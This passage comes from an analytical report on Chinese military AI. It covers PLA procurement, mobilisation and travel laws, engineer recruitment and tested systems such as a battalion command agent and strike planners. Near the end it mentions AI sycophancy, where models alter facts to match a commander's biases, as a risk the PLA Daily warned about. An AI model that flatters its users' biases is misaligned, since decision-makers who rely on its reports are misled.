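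AI's real share of the budget must be larger. The data contain no classified contracts, and 767 of the notices have no price. The data also lack a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023 and exclude medical projects. An AI system that a state company builds into a new missile would not appear unless somebody advertised it separately. McFaul and colleagues say they almost certainly underestimate what the PLA buys, but nobody outside China can say by how much.

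The collection probably also includes some contracts with little AI in them. The researchers' definition covers drones, virtual reality and data collection as well as machine learning. To find matching notices, they searched project titles for keywords and had an OpenAI language model classify each notice. A person resolved disagreements between the two methods. The keywords include general terms such as "software", "data" and "server", so a contract for an ordinary database might be included if the language model also classified it as AI-related.

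McFaul and colleagues also compared how often each group won the contracts it bid for. Nontraditional vendors and research institutions each won 61 per cent, and state-owned enterprises won 63 per cent. The researchers think this challenges the belief that state companies face little competition, at least for contracts like these. The comparison is limited because each notice names at most three bidders, and the percentages cover only organisations that had won at least twice, which leaves out roughly 2,000 bidders that never won. If most of those were small private companies, the success rate for private bidders as a whole would be much lower.

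### Shanghai Jiao Tong University

Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a leading Chinese university with no direct military affiliation, won 15 of the AI-related contracts, more than twice as many as Tsinghua. Two of the Seven Sons, Harbin Engineering University and Nanjing University of Science and Technology, won ten and nine. One of Shanghai Jiao Tong's contracts, from November 2023, was for research on a "bidirectional control method" for a decision-making neural network. It is unclear from the title what the network would decide.

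The university had already signed research agreements with the state aviation and shipbuilding conglomerates, and in 2022 its president publicly praised its work on military-civil fusion. At the average price for research institutions, 15 contracts would be worth about $2.4 million over two years, a modest sum for a university of its size.

Some universities with much weaker military links won contracts too. McFaul and colleagues checked 51 universities against the China Defence Universities Tracker, an Australian Strategic Policy Institute database that rates the risk of working with Chinese institutions. The tracker rated 29 of them high or very high risk and 14 medium or low risk, and did not cover the other eight. East China Normal University, rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. Beijing University of Technology,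 which the tracker did not cover, won a contract for a prototype system to help a swarm navigate.

Chinese universities' defence ties make it difficult for foreign universities to keep working with them. After a US House committee cited Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua for such ties in September 2024, the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong, and the University of California, Berkeley, ended its own with Tsinghua. But a defence contract in one engineering department is poor evidence that a medical laboratory on the same campus does military work. CSET quotes Bresnick telling the *Wall Street Journal* that there was "a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy".

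### DeepSeek, Qwen and Zhipu

Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and DeepSeek have their headquarters, was home to only five of the 331 repeat winners that McFaul and colleagues could locate. Their data end in December 2024, shortly before DeepSeek became famous abroad. Since then, the PLA has shown clear interest in both companies' language models.

The main public source is a report that the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published on 20 November 2026. The committees had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese models, and they also examined Chinese military purchasing records. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an account of the report by the Indian news agency IANS, describes several of these records.

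The oldest, from October 2024, was a request to run Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network, where staff could adapt them. In January 2026 the PLA wanted servers for a command system that would support both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In May it asked for comments on a plan to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models on an internal network with no internet connection. In July one notice named DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise attacking and defending computer systems, and another asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records. The committees did not identify a real operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

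A company's name in one of these tenders does not prove that the company is working with the PLA. The developers publish versions of these models as open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that a model learned in training and run it on their own computers. The PLA can do this without the developer's help or knowledge. In the United States, Airbnb runs a customised Qwen for customer support. Both Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash told the investigators that they had neither paid a Chinese model developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one. A PLA unit could be in the same position. The money from such a tender would go to whoever supplies the servers and makes the model work on them, which might be a small contractor like many of those in the award notices.

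The evidence on Zhipu goes beyond the tenders. According to the committees, people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand the bureau's work to include cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the unit and the company, but did not report what the visitors discussed. The visits could have been for sales meetings, requests for technical help or security inspections. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they published.

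The committees' Republican chairmen were also arguing for Washington to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. In the foreword to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), they write that Chinese AI developers increasingly "answer to Beijing" and describe the developers' support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. That support is relevant, but it doesn't show that a company takes orders from the military.

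Several of the companies deny military ties. After the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, the company said it was "not a Chinese military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy" and called the decision arbitrary, according to the Global Times' *Alibaba sues US Department of War over 1260H tag*. It then sued the Pentagon, arguing that its business is commercial and has no connection with the PLA, according to Dang (2026), *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist*. Baidu, the search engine and AI company, called its own listing "entirely baseless", as quoted in Prothom Alo's *BYD, Baidu, Alibaba, other tech giants are aiding China's military*. Zhipu had earlier said much the same about the US Commerce Department's 2025 decision to restrict its purchases of American technology, according to World Journal's *黑名單中企智譜 疑用Nvidia晶片練AI*.

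These companies were responding to American blacklists, not to the House committees' findings about tenders and visits, and IANS quotes no reply to the report from the Chinese developers. Companies with customers abroad would also be expected to issue such denials. Listing does not bring formal sanctions, but the Pentagon can no longer contract with listed firms, and from 2027 it cannot buy their products through third parties. Alibaba could still be telling the truth, since the PLA can use Qwen without buying anything from Alibaba.

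### Policy or profit

The award notices are consistent with two explanations. Military-civil fusion may be working, with private firms and civilian universities taking on military work because the Party lowered the barriers. Or companies may have been attracted by the military's money and would have sought contracts without a national strategy.

The timing is some evidence that the fusion policy brought in new vendors. Among the repeat winners, 73 nontraditional vendors were founded between 2015 and 2017, just as Xi was making fusion a national strategy. Barriers to military contracts had often been insurmountable for private firms, so something had to change before so many of them could win. But Chinese technology companies in general were also booming in those years, and many of the older vendors now advertise AI on their websites, which suggests that they are following demand. Yoram Evron,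 whom McFaul and colleagues cite, found that the procurement reforms had only limited success, and state companies are still protected from competition for major weapons. McFaul and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the policy caused the pattern they found.

The two accounts are compatible, because fusion depends partly on the profit motive. An official who opens a tender to private companies wants them to seek sales. The study cannot show how many of them would have bid without the reforms, because it covers only two years, both long after the main changes. Notices from before 2013 would help, as would a comparison with a kind of military purchase that the reforms did not affect.

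The reforms probably made it easier for small companies to compete, and money was much of their reason for doing so. Nothing in the notices suggests that anyone ordered these companies to bid. The government could still claim some credit, and the growth in notices between 2023 and 2024 is at least consistent with its aims.

### The American comparison

The United States also buys AI from commercial companies, and some of its public contracts are far larger than China's. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together, the four maximums exceed the value of all the priced notices in the Georgetown data. However, the Pentagon may spend less than the maximums, and the Chinese total excludes anything secret. McFaul and colleagues took the term "nontraditional vendor" from the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body that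 published a report on making more use of such firms.

American companies have more freedom than Chinese ones to argue about military work in public. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, after thousands of its employees protested. Alibaba is in a public dispute with the Pentagon, but it is hard to imagine it having one with the PLA. An American AI company can also announce a Pentagon contract in a press release, while a Chinese company that announced a PLA contract would give Washington a reason to blacklist it.

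## Does China mobilise its engineers for military AI?

A government can mobilise engineers by ordering them to do military work, or steer them towards it with university places, salaries and research money. Some people who call China's engineers "mobilised" mean only that the country has so many that its armed forces can always find some. An engineer in Hangzhou who writes software for the PLA might be obeying a legal order, might have joined a state arms company after studying at a university with close ties to it, or might work for a firm that won a contract. It matters which of these is common, because she would be unable to refuse only if there was an order.

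### What the mobilisation law allows

The main legal basis for compulsion is the National Defence Mobilisation Law. China's legislature first adopted it in 2010 and passed a revised version on 28 August 2026, which took effect on 1 October. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) reports that the revised law defines mobilisation as measures to move the country rapidly between peace and war and turn economic and social strength into defence capabilities. The revision also adds a commitment to develop mobilisation capabilities "in emerging fields".

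The *National Defense Mobilization Law Draft Revision* (2026), which the National People's Congress released for comment in April, is the fullest public account of how the revised law would work. Under the draft, the Congress's Standing Committee decides whether to mobilise all or part of the country, and the president then issues the order. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the State Council and the Central Military Commission can take the necessary measures before the Standing Committee decides, reporting to it as they do so.

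Once the state has decided to mobilise, local governments can call on men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 for "defence service" (国防勤务), which means supporting military operations, protecting people from the effects of war or helping to keep order. The age limits do not apply to people with special technical skills, so a county could call on a 70-year-old retired sonar engineer. People who support military operations work under military command, while their employers continue to pay them. If someone refuses to serve, the county government sets a deadline and forces them to comply if they miss it. It can also fine companies that refuse.

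*Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources* (2026), from Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, gives the same ages for the final law but describes them as limits for military service. That is misleading, at least for the draft, which covers calling up reservists in a separate chapter. The Ukrainian service also presents threats to China's "unity" as a new ground for mobilisation, but the National People's Congress' *National Defense Mobilization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2010) already included them. The new ground is a threat to China's "development interests", which could mean almost anything. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank cited in Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*, thinks the revised wording might let Beijing use the law in situations short of war.

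The draft's list of organisations that must perform defence service includes transport, telecommunications, cybersecurity, news media and defence research, but not AI companies. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), a summary of the final law by a company that sells background checks on Chinese firms, does not mention AI developers in its version of the list either. A local government could still call on an AI company or its staff under the general power to mobilise organisations and citizens. The draft also requires companies that supply data or software for military production to put that work first during mobilisation.

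Hoffman argues in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* that the law makes AI developers directly accountable to wartime planning, that their duties are continuous, and that a model such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is therefore a "mobilizable asset". This fairly describes what the state could do with the model in a war, but the peacetime duties are narrower. Companies that already have a wartime research or production task would have to stockpile equipment, data and software for it and hold drills, and everybody would have to answer official surveys of resources. No article in the draft lets a PLA unit order DeepSeek's researchers to build a targeting system in peacetime.

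Beijing has not announced a national or regional mobilisation under either version of the law, so the wartime provisions have not yet applied to AI staff or anyone else.

It is also uncertain how well they would work. Thorne (2024), in *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, testified to the USCC that the system had long suffered from confusion over responsibilities, too few staff, and local officials who neglected it because they were busy with economic growth. He thought Chinese leaders nonetheless had moderate and growing confidence in it. Since 2022 they have been moving its administration from the military to the civilian offices in charge of economic planning.

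Chinese researchers have found a similar gap between what China owns and what it could quickly use. China has about 70 per cent of the world's drone-making capacity, but according to Domino Theory, a study from the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that the industry could meet only 60 per cent of the country's wartime needs. An article from Dong Fang Hong, a defence think tank in Beijing, blamed the shortfall mainly on the difficulty of getting civilian firms to support the military. Getting support from AI researchers would probably be harder than getting it from drone factories, because their work is more difficult to list in a survey or redirect at short notice.

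### The intelligence law

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 applies in peacetime, so it is more relevant to what engineers do now. Its Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Another article allows intelligence agencies to ask for that help.

The law is of limited use for getting weapons built. An intelligence agency could plausibly use it to demand a company's data or an engineer's help in getting into a computer system. Using it to assign someone to a drone laboratory for three years would be a stretch, and the law does not set out how such an assignment would work. There is no public case of the authorities using it to make AI staff do military work, but anyone who received a request would have to keep it secret, so the lack of known cases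 is weak evidence that there have been none.

### Militia units inside companies

China's militia is legally part of its armed forces, alongside the PLA and the People's Armed Police. Companies and universities form some of its units from their own staff. Members of the cyber units wear uniforms and train like soldiers, according to *Cyber Militias Redux* (2025), a study by the security research company Margin Research. According to the study's subtitle, an employee's boss might also be their platoon leader.

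Margin Research's *Mobilizing Cyber Power* (2025) describes the members as civilian volunteers who answer to both the local government and the PLA. Some may not be entirely willing, since it could be awkward to refuse a manager who decides on promotions. The units mainly support network defence, but PLA writers also expect them to help with attacks in a conflict over Taiwan or the South China Sea. Margin Research finds that since reforms began in 2018, the units have drawn on leading commercial cybersecurity firms as well as universities and state companies.

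These are cyber units, and an engineer who spends some weekends practising how to defend a telephone network is not building military AI. The closest link to AI is the "new-type" militia units Thorne describes, which recruit professionals in AI, robotics and unmanned systems, including some from private companies. Such a unit might send a drone maker's engineers to repair aircraft or update their software near the front.

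Thorne also found that the militia's training had long been poor, partly because military and business needs conflict. A company that releases programmers for a week of drills loses a week of their work. In 2024 the authorities began encouraging localities to share training resources and teach more advanced subjects, such as flying drones.

### Travel limits

The clearest example of the Chinese state restricting AI engineers is its limits on their travel. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some AI founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. The report, carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, relied on unnamed sources who did not make clear how many people the rule covered. Officials were choosing people for their importance to the country, not just their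 seniority or employer. China has long had similar rules for nuclear scientists, prominent academics and managers of state companies, but extending them to private firms was unusual.

In September the authorities told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children would also need approval, even for short trips. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), another Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says this is not an outright ban.

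A separate regulation, State Council Order No. 841, took effect on 15 September. It lets the government stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (CNA, *China's new tech, national security exit-entry rules take effect*). The regulation sets no length for these bans, and a person may get no warning (National Law Review, *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans*, 2026). The immigration authority told the state-run Global Times that ordinary travellers had nothing to worry about (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities*, 2026).

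These travel rules are compulsory and apply to engineers whose skills the PLA could use, but they do not direct anyone to work for it. A DeepSeek researcher who cannot fly to California can still work on a chatbot. Bloomberg's sources said the purpose was to stop technology leaking abroad. Officials were worried partly because Meta had bought Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore. The rules might help the PLA indirectly by keeping skilled people in the country, but they might also persuade ambitious engineers to leave earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important.

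### Universities, scholarships and jobs

Most engineers who do military work in China probably entered it through their education and the job market. The best-known route is the Seven Sons of National Defence, a group of universities under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology: Beihang University, the Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Harbin Institute of Technology, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. They also teach civilian subjects, but they have close research ties to arms companies, which recruit heavily among their students.

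The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which runs the database of Chinese defence universities, estimated in 2019 that more than 10,000 of the Seven Sons' graduates went into defence research each year, just under 30 per cent of those who took jobs. That share is high compared with an ordinary university, and it means the Seven Sons supply the arms industry on a large scale. But about 70 per cent of the graduates who took jobs went to work elsewhere, even though these universities are the most closely tied to the arms industry. The estimate is now seven years old. It also covers every kind of engineering, so the number who work on AI must be much smaller.

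China's Ministry of Education expected about 12.7 million people to graduate from universities and colleges in 2026. Officials say that more than five million people a year graduate in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. If about 10,000 Seven Sons graduates still enter defence each year, they make up roughly 0.2 per cent of those technical graduates. The true national share is larger because arms companies also recruit from other universities, but there is no reliable public figure. Even if the number were several times higher, the great majority of Chinese engineers would still work in civilian jobs.

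The PLA also trains its own specialists. The National University of Defense Technology in Changsha reports to the Central Military Commission and has built some of China's fastest supercomputers. Its cadets become officers and go where the PLA posts them. They cannot easily leave, but they accept this when they enrol, as cadets do at military academies elsewhere.

The PLA used to pay the costs of some students at civilian universities in return for later service as officers, under a system much like the American Reserve Officers' Training Corps. It stopped taking new students from secondary schools in 2017 and turned to recruiting university graduates. Since 2018 it has also held a national examination to recruit civilian staff (文职人员), who work in areas such as research, teaching, medicine and engineering without becoming soldiers. A software engineer can apply for one of these posts much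 as they might for a civil service job.

State arms companies can offer benefits that start-ups often can't, such as a secure job and help with residence rights in a large city, but they are less able to compete on pay for the best AI researchers. In early 2025 DeepSeek advertised research jobs at up to about 1.5 million yuan a year, far more than an ordinary engineer at a state institute would expect. Bloomberg found that most of China's leading AI specialists emerged at the big technology companies and private start-ups, which is why the travel rules had to cover those companies too.

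Some engineers do military work without choosing a military career, because their employer wins a PLA contract. McFaul and colleagues found that the PLA's nontraditional vendors often advertise their work on dual-use technology, so their staff may write much the same code for a port, a police force and an army brigade. Officials could bring more engineers into military AI by funding more of these contracts, without ordering any engineer to do the work.

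### The chip-machine project

The best-documented recent case of the Chinese state organising engineers towards one technical goal is an effort to build a chipmaking machine. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produces extreme ultraviolet light, which chipmakers use to print the smallest circuits. The engineers were building factory equipment, not weapons, though the chips could eventually go into AI data centres, phones or weapons. People who knew about the work compared it to the Manhattan Project, the wartime American atomic bomb programme, because of its secrecy and scale.

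Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Its machines fire lasers at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second to create the light, then focus it with extremely precise mirrors. The Chinese team finished its prototype in early 2025, and by December the machine was producing the light but had not made a working chip. The mirrors and other optical parts were the main difficulty. The government wanted working chips by 2028, although people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

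The project combined central direction with generous pay. Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, runs the semiconductor strategy that includes the project. Huawei coordinates a network of firms and state institutes with thousands of engineers. A national recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered experts from abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan and help buying a home. One of the institutes involved advertised "uncapped" salaries for researchers with doctorates.

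Recruits from ASML worked under false names and carried matching identity cards. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled parts from existing machines while a camera filmed each desk, and they received a bonus when they succeeded. Employees on Huawei's chip teams often slept at work and could not go home during the week.

This account comes mainly from a few anonymous sources, supported in places by patents and official documents. The Chinese authorities and Huawei did not answer Reuters' questions. The government and Huawei recruited their engineers, then imposed rules that resembled those of a military base. None of the sources described the state drafting engineers into the project.

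The case also suggests that the number of engineers alone is a poor guide to what China can build. China already had millions of engineers in 2019, yet Reuters' sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without a small group of ASML veterans who knew how it worked, including the company's former head of light source technology. A large supply of graduates helped with the slow work of taking parts apart, but could not replace the veterans' experience.

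### Why abundance is not enough

The PLA's staffing difficulties support the same conclusion. Margin Research thinks cyber militias are useful partly because they can relieve active-duty units that are overstretched at busy times. The PLA is also short of qualified factory inspectors and capable commanders. Even with five million technical graduates a year, a country can have trouble finding people who understand both machine learning and how a brigade fights, especially if private companies will pay them several times as much.

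A large pool of engineers gives the arms companies more candidates and allows hundreds of small firms to compete for the PLA's contracts. But the pool existed before the current interest in military AI, and most of the people in it work on something else. So although the state can draw on the pool, its size is little evidence that anyone has mobilised it.

### The American comparison

The United States uses similar inducements. Its Reserve Officers' Training Corps pays for students' degrees in return for military service, and the Pentagon's SMART scholarships do the same for science and engineering students who agree to work as civilians in its laboratories. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives, including the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir, lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise on technology. If the PLA had given an Alibaba executive a similar rank,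 many Americans would have taken it as proof that the PLA controlled the company.

The United States also has compulsory powers. The Defense Production Act allows the president to make companies put government orders first, and Congress could bring back conscription in a major war. The two countries differ more in how they treat engineers outside the military. Americans with security clearances have to report foreign travel, but they accepted that condition to get the clearance. The Chinese rules apply to people in private AI companies who may never have sought access to state secrets.

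The evidence therefore best supports the view that China directs engineers towards military work through universities, jobs and contracts. The same methods serve many civilian aims, and most engineers never enter defence work. Legal compulsion is a real possibility in a war over Taiwan, and the August revision was partly a preparation for such a conflict. In peacetime, the known restrictions on AI staff concern whether they can leave China, while pay, employers and personal choice still strongly influence what they work on.

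## What is the Chinese military known to be testing?

Outsiders know of many Chinese military AI projects but can confirm the use of only a few in ordinary units. Headlines often describe a project as tested or deployed when it is at an earlier stage. A PLA unit may only have requested it in a public notice, engineers may only have simulated it on a computer, or a manufacturer may only have shown it at a parade or on television. A test means trying the real equipment or software under realistic conditions.

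*AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a chapter from NBR, an American research institute that studies Asia, concludes that nobody can accurately measure how far AI has spread through the PLA because reliable information is lacking. The table therefore gives the furthest stage that public evidence supports for each system. Some systems may be further along in secret.

| Function | System | Furthest stage in public evidence |
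|---|---|---|
| Advising commanders | Software for targeting, submarine detection, forecasting and deepfakes | Requested |
| Advising commanders | "Digital chief of staff" for battalions | Simulated, with five officers for comparison |
| Advising commanders | Air force strike planner | Tested with live weapons, used in exercises |
| Advising commanders | Norinco's precision strike system | Tested in an exercise |
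| Training | Rocket Force's simulated enemy | In use at one brigade |
| Air defence | Algorithm on the frigate *Qinzhou* | On a ship in service, according to state media |
| Swarms | Beihang's "hawks and doves" | Simulated |
| Swarms | 200 drones under one soldier | Tested, according to state television |
| Swarms | Swarm 1 truck launcher | Shown |
| Swarms | Jiutian mother ship | First flight |
| Crewless vehicles | Robot wolves, large uncrewed submarines | Shown |
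| Crewless vehicles | GJ-11 stealth drone | Shown flying beside crewed fighters |

### What PLA units asked for

The requests for proposal from 2023 and 2024 give the widest view of what the PLA wants. Probasco and colleagues used keyword searches and a language model to find them in a larger set of purchasing documents. A language model also translated each notice into English, and the researchers read a large subset and checked it against the Chinese originals.

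The researchers' total of more than 9,000 requests covers everything they judged to support AI or autonomous systems, from vision software to data storage and factory robots. The published study covers a smaller group, mainly software for command, communications, intelligence and targeting, and leaves most robots, autonomous vehicles and satellites for later work. The researchers did not count requests by purpose, because some were too vague to classify and others had several purposes. The study therefore shows that the PLA wanted both sonar software and deepfake software, but not which it wanted more.

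American forces divide targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a moment, striking, and assessing the damage. Most of the Chinese targeting requests were for help with the first three, and many asked for software that fuses data from several sensors. Suppose one vision model gives a 60 per cent chance that an object in a satellite's radar image is a missile launcher, and another gives 70 per cent from a drone's video. If launchers and harmless lorries were equally likely beforehand, and the two models' errors are independent, the combined chance is about 78 per cent. But a good decoy could fool both sensors, and the software would then give the wrong answer a higher probability than either model did.

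Other units wanted to recognise camouflaged soldiers, help missiles tell a target from the clutter around it, and estimate structural damage from drone photographs.

Submarine detection usually starts with underwater microphones. Engineers can turn the recordings into images that show which frequencies are loud at each moment, and train a model to recognise the pattern of a particular propeller or pump. But quiet submarines make little sound to recognise, and a model needs many recordings of the vessels it has to find. Some PLA units instead asked for models of what the sea normally does. They wanted predictions of tides, currents, waves and fog, and a picture of routine shipping traffic based on the identification signals that merchant ships broadcast. Anything unusual would then stand out. The same models would help a fishing fleet or a marine biologist, but the researchers assume a military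 purpose because the PLA was the customer.

The forecasting requests were for software that collects news, social media posts and business data to predict social unrest, political tension and natural disasters. One unit wanted a tool to record the time, place and circumstances of certain events and predict how they would develop. Another wanted help planning responses to "major international and domestic events", so the PLA may be interested in unrest in China as well as abroad.

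Forecasts of this kind tend to produce many false alarms because serious unrest is rare. If it occurred in ten of every 1,000 city-weeks, a model that caught nine of those ten and raised a false alarm in 10 per cent of the calm weeks would issue 108 warnings. Only nine would be right, so a commander who acted on every warning would usually be responding to a false alarm. The requests do not indicate how accurate the PLA expected its forecasts to be.

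The most elaborate deepfake request was for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would gather video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a searchable library. Operators could put faces from the library into other footage, or generate whole scenes with matching voices. The PLA also wanted protection against deepfakes, and one notice specified four detection models and three datasets for testing them.

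Other requests concerned the people a deepfake might target. One platform would map social circles online and simulate how a message spreads through them. In The Wall Street Journal's *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes*, Bresnick called a tender for a mobile psychological warfare unit a "fever dream" and wondered whether any company could deliver it.

That doubt applies to the whole collection, because a request isn't evidence that anyone built the system or that it worked. Probasco and colleagues also found the space requests so short that it was unclear whether "algorithm" meant a machine-learning model or only ordinary orbital mathematics, and whether "target" meant something to shoot at or only something to detect.

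### Military language models

Laboratories and companies have produced prototypes of some of what the PLA asked for. Researchers with PLA ties adapted a model from the American company Meta into ChatBIT, which answers questions on military subjects. It beat Vicuna-13B, an older open model, by 1.6 to 3.2 points on four standard scores. Those scores are based on how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so they are weak evidence that ChatBIT would give an officer good advice. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, experts at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences see uses for such models in translation, intelligence analysis and propaganda.

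The People's Armed Police has its own prototype. In *“艾武大模型+”*, Cui, Gao and colleagues describe a model from the force's engineering university in Xi'an that works with several kinds of data and understands military jargon for particular tasks. They also propose using it to pass instructions to crewed and uncrewed vehicles.

China Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* describes a commercial product from DataExa that comes with its own hardware. The product includes an encyclopedia of US military facilities, a digital battlefield map and software agents that play out war games. The illustrations come from DataExa, which has an incentive to make the product look finished.

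### The "digital chief of staff"

In April 2026, news outlets in countries including Peru and Pakistan covered a Chinese experiment with a language-model agent designed to help run a battalion. Researchers from the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), led by Huang Bo, built the agent. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) traces the story to a 12 March paper in the Chinese journal *Command Control and Simulation*. Most foreign readers learned of it through the *South China Morning Post*, which Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani* credits as its source.

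The NUDT agent revises a commander's critical information requirements, the list of things he must know in order to decide. A battalion landing on a beach, for example, might need to know whether the bridge inland will hold a tank. Staff write the list before a battle, but it goes out of date as soon as fighting starts, and they have to revise it while reports pour in. In the NUDT system, a language model reads the reports, a constantly updated map records positions, and the software compares the result with military doctrine to find what is missing.

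The simulated battle was an amphibious landing of the kind the PLA would attempt on Taiwan. As armoured units pushed inland, an enemy armoured battalion moved. The agent found no information about the enemy's reserves, which could have meant an ambush, and within seconds proposed reconnaissance. Accounts differ, importantly, on whether the software only recommended sending scouts, as Digi24 reports, or assigned the units itself, as La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* (2026) reports.

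The researchers compared the agent with five military experts who had served for 12 years on average and had experience in research on amphibious warfare. The main result was a decision cycle 43 per cent faster. CW Pakistan describes this as the command team acting faster "than before", so the comparison seems to be between the team with the tool and the team without it, rather than between the tool and the experts. It is also unclear whether the figure means a 43 per cent cut in time, which would shorten a ten-minute cycle to 5.7 minutes, or a 43 per cent increase in speed, which would shorten it to seven. La República reports that response times to critical situations fell by almost half, which fits a 43 per cent cut in time better.

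The test had five participants, too few to separate the effect of the software from differences between them. The developers also wrote the test, and a faster decision can be a worse one. The published trial was a simulation, although several headlines reported that the system had been deployed. The agent is part of "a command information platform capable of supporting battalion-level operations", but this description does not show that any battalion uses it. Deng, Jiang and colleagues at the same university had already published *基于知识图谱的指挥员关键信息需求生成方法* (2022), which proposed generating a commander's information requirements from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things.

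Press accounts of this journal also call for care. In January 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported, based on a paper published there, that a military laboratory had connected its AI to Baidu's chatbot. Baidu's shares fell 11.5 per cent in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argues that the story misrepresented a vague and badly written paper that involved no military AI and no experiment on the chatbot. The accounts of the 2026 trial are more detailed and include faults that the developers admitted, which makes a similar mistake less likely.

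The agent relies heavily on past data. Digi24 describes a "cold start" problem, in which the software has no data to draw on if a commander is new or has no record of earlier decisions. Xi's purges have made new commanders more common. The developers had tested only conventional landings and thought that cities and mountains would need further work.

In the landing trial, the agent recalled vital data with more than 90 per cent accuracy when jamming disrupted communications. This tested its memory, but the reported results do not cover how it handles false reports from an enemy. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested language models on 136 military scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, scored 0.84 with full information, 0.74 when 40 per cent of the information was missing, and 0.48 when 40 per cent of it was contradictory. Newer models may do better, but the pattern suggests that deception is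 harder for models to handle than missing information.

A related weakness is that models may alter facts to match their users' biases. Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports that the PLA's own newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, called for action against such models. A tool that learns from a commander's earlier decisions could be especially prone to this, since it might learn to confirm his habits.

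### Planning strikes and training for them

In August 2026 Chinese state television presented an air force "intelligent strike planning system" for large operations, built by a team under Senior Colonel Deng Jianping. According to *Chiny przyspieszyły najtrudniejszą część wojny* (Łysoń, 2026), the system ranks targets, assigns them to units, suggests weapons and schedules the waves of an attack.

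Air raids are difficult to plan because their parts depend on one another. A bomber may be able to reach its target only after another aircraft has destroyed a radar, and it needs a free corridor, an escort, and a tanker in the right place. If the enemy switches on a second radar, planners must recalculate much of the schedule. Software can compare many arrangements quickly, but an error about one radar can spread through the whole plan.

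According to the broadcast, the PLA tested the system with live missiles and guided bombs, then used it to support an exercise with more than 100 tactical units. The broadcast also said the system had been used many times. This is stronger evidence than a request or a laboratory score, but it doesn't show how fast the software works, how often staff officers correct its plans, or whether it performs better than an ordinary headquarters. Łysoń notes that the system may rely on machine learning, older optimisation methods or fixed rules, so viewers can't learn much from the label "AI". The broadcasters presented it as an aid to a human who remains responsible, and did not suggest that it can approve a target.

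That presentation matches the official line. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles for phrases that leave the final decision to a human commander. He found such wording in 45 articles from 2018 and 153 from 2025. The counts show what the military leadership allows its newspaper to print, but not how tired officers treat plans that software produces in seconds.

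In *New Products Show China's Quest to Automate Battle*, Singer and Graham (2025) report that a system from Norinco, a state arms company, dispatched drones during a PLA exercise and used their data to model the battlefield, track targets, devise strike plans, pass firing information to weapons and order follow-up strikes. Defense One (2025) links the system to the Information Support Force's effort to build a network that joins sensors to weapons, and describes its autonomy as blurring the line between human oversight and machine execution. A product description is unlikely to show how much a person had to approve during the exercise, which is the important question.

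The navy has put an algorithm on the guided-missile frigate *Qinzhou* to cover blind spots during air defence engagements, according to an official military website that Military Times quoted in spring 2026. The ship entered service in 2025 and has held a combat drill in the South China Sea. If the official account is right, this is one of the few systems on the list that has reached an operational unit, but the announcement included no test results.

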